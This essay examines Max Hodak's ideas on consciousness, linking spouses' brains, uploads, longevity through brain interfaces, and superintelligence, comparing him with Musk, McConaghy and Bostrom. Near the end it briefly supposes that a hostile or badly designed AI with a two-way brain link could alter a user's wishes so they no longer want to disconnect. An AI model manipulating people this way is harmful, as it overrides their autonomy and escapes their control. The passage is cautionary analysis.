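In the essay, Hodak tentatively suggests that experience arises when feedback control spends energy to hold a representation stable. A thermostat uses simple feedback control when it measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. In the brain, feedback control would keep a representation steady while noise and new input constantly disturb it. If the theory is right, two brains would presumably share an experience when one control process held one representation steady across both. That would explain why conversation does not merge people, even though it makes their brains represent similar things. But a thermostat also spends energy to keep something steady, so whether the theory implies that it has experiences depends largely on what counts as a representation. Hodak puts his certainty at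 "medium-low".

He is more confident that an answer is coming. In May 2025 he told the Moonshots podcast that physics still lacked an account of what determines the point at which two experiences become one, and that he increasingly expected to have it within five years. In the Eagleman interview he said the breakthrough would earn several Nobel prizes. He has been less clear about what kind of physics he is looking for. He told Y Combinator that consciousness might involve new fundamental laws or might emerge from the known ones. A law stating which patterns of signals produce experience would fit his argument about the radio, but a new force or field inside the brain would threaten it.

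The neuroscientist Anil Seth's account needs no new physics. According to SelfAwarePatterns' summary, *Anil Seth's theory of consciousness* (2021), the brain makes predictions about the body as well as the outside world, and the self is a set of these predictions. They concern the state of the body, the perspective from which a person perceives and the feeling of acting freely, and they help the brain regulate the body. This suggests that a person has one point of view because the brain manages one body.

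Two linked spouses would still have two bodies to manage, so a wide connection might give each brain much more to predict without making the couple one self. Seth's account is better at explaining why people feel like single selves than why they feel anything at all. Hodak wants physics to explain why people feel anything, but whether two people could merge depends at least as much on why each feels like a single self.

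### Checking a theory from the inside

Hodak suspects that intelligence and consciousness are independent, so a creature or machine could have either one without the other. If he is right, behaviour cannot settle whether a system is conscious. When an animal responds to a light, a researcher can always say that the animal used the information, without mentioning experience. Hodak concludes that people may have to check a theory of consciousness by having the experiences it predicts.

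In the interview with Eagleman, Hodak's test case is the added sense for three-dimensional fields. A theory would have to specify the brain activity that produces such a perception. An implant would then create that activity, and the volunteer would find out whether the field appeared as something new. Hodak thinks ordinary electrodes are too crude for this. An electrode in the visual cortex drives many neurons at once, including some that represent colour and others that represent movement, so the person sees a flash with a location and little else. He wants a biohybrid implant because it might control hundreds of thousands of neurons individually.

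A success would be impressive if the theory had predicted what the new sense would be like. If the volunteer just learned to use the signals, the explanation might be that the cortex is good at finding meaning in whatever input it gets. Volunteers can also be wrong about what caused the experiences they report. Hodak told Y Combinator that in early sessions with PRIMA, patients who had heard a tone with each flash later reported a flash when only the tone played. They needed a few hours of practice to separate real signals from phantom ones.

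Hodak's larger hope is that this research will let engineers build consciousness. He says AI research ends in superintelligent machines and BCI research ends in conscious ones, and that the two eventually combine in "conscious machines that we can be part of". In the *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* interview, he imagined such a machine as a third hemisphere, connected over a network, that would change the boundaries of the brain and therefore of the person.

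If a person joined their brain to a machine to find out whether the machine is conscious, the result would be hard to interpret. Suppose a volunteer connects to an artificial hemisphere and has a richer experience. The machine might be contributing experience of its own, or it might be sending signals from which the volunteer's brain produces all of the experience. PRIMA's camera also adds to what a patient sees, and nobody concludes that the camera is conscious. Researchers could tell these two explanations apart only by relying on the theory of consciousness that the experiment was supposed to test.

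### The dying spouse and the upload

Hodak expects the first people to link their brains to be long-married couples in which one partner is dying. On Moonshots Podcast, he said they might spend the last year of the illness connected. Partners already rely on each other to remember things, and the link would take this much further. Their representations would gradually even out, and Hodak thinks the two might become one agent past some threshold. When the ill partner's brain died, that agent would lose many neurons but carry on, so the death would be "a stroke that you recover from".

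People can survive a loss on that scale. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy, and the child is still the same child. But the remaining hemisphere had always belonged to that child, whereas the couple would first have to become one agent. If they stayed two agents, as the Hogans have, the survivor would keep many of the dead partner's memories, but the partner would still be dead. It would be very hard to tell which had happened, because in either case the survivor might sincerely report remembering both lives.

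Hodak contrasts the couple with a destructive upload, in which a machine destroys a brain while scanning it and uses the scan to run a simulation accurate to the atom. The copy would remember the person's life and believe it had survived, and Hodak grants that from its own perspective it would probably be right. But he says the prospect would not make him feel better about dying of cancer, because it would be like telling himself "I'll be survived by my friends". If intelligence and consciousness are separate, the copies might think and act exactly like the originals while experiencing nothing, and nobody could reliably check. Arena Magazine also describes this danger.

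Both cases are attempts at substrate independence, the idea that a mind could continue in something other than its original brain. Running a conscious mind on silicon would require a theory of consciousness that does not yet exist, but moving into a second living brain would not, because brains are already known to produce experience. This is why the link appeals to Hodak as a practical option. He accepts that the two personalities would partly average out, leaving the person who continued somewhat different from the one who fell ill.

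Hodak thinks people fall into two camps. Some want their goals and influence to live on, and are content with a copy. Others, including Hodak, will accept a changed personality as long as their experience continues without a break. The usual reply to the second camp is that everyone loses consciousness at night and wakes up untroubled. Hodak agrees, but says this doesn't make him feel better. He thinks people choose their metaphysics on this question early in life and can't be argued out of it, though he guesses that most would choose continuity if they actually faced the decision.

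Hodak's own solution to the teleportation problem is the hardest case for this view. In the problem, a machine scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Hodak suggests linking the two brains for a moment before the original is destroyed, and says that even brief continuity would be enough. But the new brain would be the same, atom for atom, if the link had failed. Hodak would have to say that the traveller survived in one case, and in the other died and was replaced by a stranger with the same memories.

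## Whether brain interfaces would keep people relevant beside AI

Hodak told Y Combinator in March 2026 that the more immediate purpose of BCIs is health care and longer life. He called it a "meme" that their goal is to merge people with machines, though he granted that there is something to the idea. He does not present BCIs mainly as a way to keep up with AI, and he described the two technologies as "parallel but very distinct stories". He has said much less about whether people will still matter beside superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

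### The longevity argument

In *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, Hodak points out that death rates from heart disease and cancer have fallen, yet everyone still dies. He proposes working around these diseases because nobody knows how to cure them. Surgeons can transplant a heart or a liver, but a brain transplant makes no sense because the person would go wherever the brain went. If doctors can keep the brain healthy and connected, the other organs become "swappable parts".

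The plan needs BCIs because few people want to live as a brain on life support. Hodak told Y Combinator that intensive care can already keep dying patients alive almost indefinitely, and that patients ask doctors to stop because their quality of life is so poor. Implants would give a brain on life support sight, hearing, balance and movement. He envisions about a kilobit per second for movement, over a hundred times the rate he quoted for cursor control in early 2025.

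It also needs machines that can replace organs outside a hospital. About a decade ago Hodak read about a 17-year-old in Boston who was waiting for new lungs. The boy did homework and played video games while connected to a machine that oxygenated his blood. Then he lost his place on the transplant list because of a complication. His doctors stopped changing the machine's filter, which clotted a week later, and he died. His intensive-care suite cost half a million dollars a month. Science wants to fit its portable machine into a backpack that such a patient could take home.

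The boy's case shows that a machine can replace lungs for a while, but it is weak evidence that one could do so for decades. The brain also ages, and dementia or stroke would still kill or impair a person with perfect replacement organs. Today's best implants only carry signals past damaged tissue. Science hopes that grafted neurons can do more. Günel, the neurosurgeon advising the company, told TechCrunch that electrodes only stop the tremors of Parkinson's disease, while transplanted cells have a good chance of stopping its progression. So far, Science has published graft results only in mice.

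Hodak predicts that by 2035 a first patient will choose between dying of pancreatic cancer and being "inserted into the matrix" (Loizos, 2025, *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something stranger*). Loizos took this to mean uploading, but a living brain with artificial senses would fit better with Hodak's dislike of the idea that a copy would outlive him.

He also thinks it "very possible" that the first people to live to a thousand are already alive. Someone whose yearly risk of death stayed at 0.1%, roughly that of a young adult, would have about a 37% chance of living another thousand years. To keep the risk that low for that long, medicine would have to protect the brain as well as the rest of the body.

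The case for working around disease instead of curing it depends on cures staying hard to find. Hodak says humanity "just isn't very good at drug discovery". But in June 2026 he told Scientific American that there were now opportunities to transform the treatment of cancer, heart disease and neurodegeneration, and gave AI much of the credit. If AI leads to those treatments, there will be less need to replace the organs these diseases destroy. Longer life might then come mostly from AI, with BCIs contributing less.

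### What Hodak expects from AI

Hodak told Moonshots Podcast in May 2025 that superintelligence is "definitely happening" and that there is "basically no way to overrate the impact". He said he had always felt he could see the future, but now had an "event horizon" somewhere between 2030 and 2035. By March 2026 he put it at 2035. This is the date past which he cannot predict, not a date for superintelligence. He also told Loizos that BCIs would be "really ubiquitous" by the late 2040s, though by his own account he cannot predict that far ahead.

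Hodak told Y Combinator that his p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, is above zero but "well below" 50%. Someone who put the risk at 2% and someone who put it at 35% could both say this, and they would probably want different policies. Hodak described himself as generally optimistic, although in the same interview he used humanity's treatment of apes to show how dangerous a greater intelligence can be.

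His June 2026 remarks appear to be his latest substantial comments on AI. He called the present a new industrial revolution that would lead to a future as far ahead of today as today is of preindustrial society. The dangers he raised were slow regulators and a public losing interest in science. By November, coverage of Hodak was about money and products. Dina, for example, reported that PRIMA was available in Germany and that Science was seeking American approval through a route for rare conditions.

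### Whether people would keep the agency

On Moonshots, Hodak said he did not know whether merging with AI was the only way through. He thought transformers, the design behind most language models, explained the cortex well, but said that "real agency in a way that is interesting or dangerous" would need something more. Developers had begun running models in loops, so that each output prompts the next step, but a human still had to start the process. Agency might therefore stay with people, and those who took part would have "a huge advantage".

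Agency is the capacity to set goals and act on them, and AI systems have become much better at acting on goals since Hodak spoke. An AI agent working through a long task also sets small goals, because it has to choose what to try next and when to give up.

A narrower version of Hodak's premise still holds, because people still choose the overall aims of such work. But they keep that role because their employers give it to them. This makes it less secure than if models were unable to do it, since employers can delegate more to models next year.

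Even if people keep the agency, they may not need implants. Someone who directs a team of AI agents by typing is also taking part, and Hodak's remark about a huge advantage could cover that person too. In March 2026 he said intelligence would become widely available "for those that have the agency to deploy it". On that reading, the scarce resource is initiative, which brain surgery does not supply.

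### Hodak and Musk compared

| | Hodak | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Problem to solve | The body fails and takes the mind with it | People will fall behind AI |
| What bandwidth is for | Richer experience, new brain areas and links between minds | Exchanging information with AI fast enough to keep up |
| Who gets implants, and when | The most disabled first, patients in need of biohybrids by 2035, most people by the late 2040s | Patients first, then able-bodied people who want one |
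| End goal | Conscious machines that people can be part of | People who share in what AI can do |

The two men agree on more than the table shows. Both start with patients and expect healthy people to use the interfaces later, though medicine is a larger part of Hodak's purpose. Science Corporation said in a March 2026 statement that its mission is to "restore and extend life by transcending the limits of biology", with no mention of AI.

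Some of the difference comes from running a different company. When Science announced its plans in 2022, it proposed using light to send information through the optic nerve. Gizmodo's *Neuralink Co-Founder Unveils Rival Company That Won’t Require Patients to Drill Holes* contrasted this with Neuralink's surgery. Hodak had already worked on living interfaces at Neuralink, and he says the biohybrid was among Science's ideas from the beginning, so the optic nerve proposal doesn't appear to have been a rejection of brain implants.

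Hodak had a commercial reason to begin with the eye. On Moonshots he said the field needs a company earning $100 million or more a year, because until then investors could lose interest and stop funding it. Loizos reports that Science would become profitable with 50 PRIMA patients a month at about $200,000 each, which comes to $120 million a year, just over his threshold.

His basic outlook has been stable for much longer, and Arena Magazine traces it to his seeing *The Matrix* in fifth grade. He does report changing his mind on one point. He told Y Combinator that ten years ago people in his field expected AI researchers to learn a great deal from neuroscience, but "it's really been the other way around". This makes AI more useful to his work, but it doesn't directly affect whether people must merge with it.

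Hodak changed companies and seems to have changed emphasis, but there is no good evidence that he once shared Musk's reason for merging with AI and later gave it up. Duke Capital Partners, which invested in Science, says he left Neuralink convinced that the tools to build something meaningful were within reach, which is a judgement about timing rather than a disagreement about purpose. He still speaks well of Musk and says he should have gone to work for someone like him earlier in his career.

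### Implants may arrive too late

Trent McConaghy, a technology entrepreneur, goes further than Hodak and argues that people should accelerate BCIs to compete with superintelligence. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he says he expects superintelligence within three to ten years and compares people beside it to ants beside people. He thinks it might respect human rights, but that nobody can count on that. He thinks a slowdown would fail because every developer would have to comply, and the United States and China are racing each other. He also rejects handing the future to machines because he wants humanity to keep an active role.

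McConaghy is more sympathetic to spreading AI so widely that many systems keep one another in check, but he also wants people to become superintelligent. His slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, lay out two tracks, one from AI to AI superintelligence and the other from humans to human superintelligence.

The problem is timing. The interview dates from early 2024, so his range runs from 2027 to 2034. Hodak expects biohybrid implants to reach patients in need by 2035 and BCIs to become common more than ten years later. McConaghy's objection to a slowdown also counts against his own plan. If a single determined developer can defeat a slowdown, BCI development has to move faster than the world's fastest AI developer.

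Devices that need no surgery could shorten the wait. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the futurist has joined Subsense, which is developing a BCI based on nanoparticles that users would snort. Hodak says purely non-invasive devices face serious physical limits on resolution, though he has an interest in saying so. Particles inside the head might escape some of those limits. Hodak also thinks ultrasound could one day improve concentration like a "digital Adderall", which would be useful but nowhere near enough to match a superintelligence.

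AI could also speed up research on implants. That help might come too late for McConaghy's goal, because an AI capable of completing the research might already have surpassed people. Hodak's longevity argument depends less on timing, because a patient who regains sight or movement benefits whichever technology came first.

### People may slow the system down

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that BCIs are an unlikely route to superintelligence. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to making sense of them. More data would hardly speed up thinking unless the rest of the brain improved to match. He argued that a device that did the work of almost the whole brain would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and surgery would be pointless because the device could work just as well outside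 the skull.

By the same reasoning, a person wired into a fast AI would often be its slowest part. Someone who needs a minute to check each decision can check only 480 in an eight-hour day, however good the connection is. Something similar has happened in chess, where teams of people and programs could once beat the best programs playing alone. The programs have since improved so much that a human partner now adds little.

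Hodak's best reply is that he wants to improve decisions rather than speed them up. Arena Magazine describes his hope of adding patches of cortex "pre-trained to have some reasoning capability". A slow decision-maker can be valuable when a few large choices matter most, as they do for a head of government. But that person could also take advice from an AI on a screen. The new cortex would have to improve judgement more than good advice does, and nobody can test whether it would until someone builds it.

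Bostrom's comparison between metal and bone is about performance. Hodak also cares about what people experience, which could depend on whether the machine is inside or outside the brain. With added cortex, a person might understand a proof themselves, whereas an external AI would only provide the result. That would be a reason to want the implant, though it would not increase the person's influence over events.

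### A connection would not make AI safe

A faster link does not give an AI better goals. A two-way link could also create a new danger, because a badly designed or hostile system could write to the brain as well as read from it. When Loizos asked what BCIs might do to society, Hodak replied, "I worry a lot more about Twitter than I do about these things". He meant that people can already manipulate one another through the eyes.

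This is a fair point about existing implants, which can write very little to the brain. It is less reassuring about the devices Hodak hopes to build, which would reach memory and reasoning. People can look away from a screen, and the kill switch in Hodak's biohybrid design offers a similar exit, but a system that had changed a person's wishes could leave them not wanting to use it.

The stronger defence of brain interfaces assumes that an AI has no goals of its own. The person connected to it would then supply them, and the main risk would be what people choose to do with the power. That assumption was easier to accept in May 2025 than it is now. A brain interface might also help people see what an AI is planning, if software could translate the model's representations for the brain. But researchers can already study those representations on a computer, so the interface would have to add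 enough to justify surgery.

### Who would get the advantage

Loizos worries about having to compete with people who have perfect recall or can calculate instantly. As a rough estimate, at PRIMA's expected price of $200,000 each, implants for some 260 million American adults would cost about $52 trillion, well above the annual output of the US economy.

Hodak expects the sickest people to get implants first. He told Y Combinator that he does not expect healthy 30-year-olds to get them soon, because this is "a very serious brain surgery". But he expects that someone who has had a stroke will eventually gain an ability that healthy people envy, and in December 2025 he thought this could happen within four or five years. Arbaugh is already a small example. He told an interviewer that he could react faster than other video-game players, and Hodak confirmed that the implant saves tens of milliseconds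 because the signal does not have to travel to a muscle.

At first, access to BCIs would depend more on diagnosis than on wealth, at least where insurers pay. Once healthy people could buy them, access would depend on price, a problem Hodak does not claim to have solved. He notes that phones and computers have become almost 90% cheaper over twenty years while people spend over ten times as much on them, and nobody minds. But he says spending ten times as much on health care "would be a catastrophe", and he expects this conflict to break the health-care system eventually.

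Implants might get cheaper, as electronics have, but surgeons' time probably would not. Owners would also depend on the company running the AI their implants connected to, which could raise its prices or withdraw the service while the implants were still in their heads.
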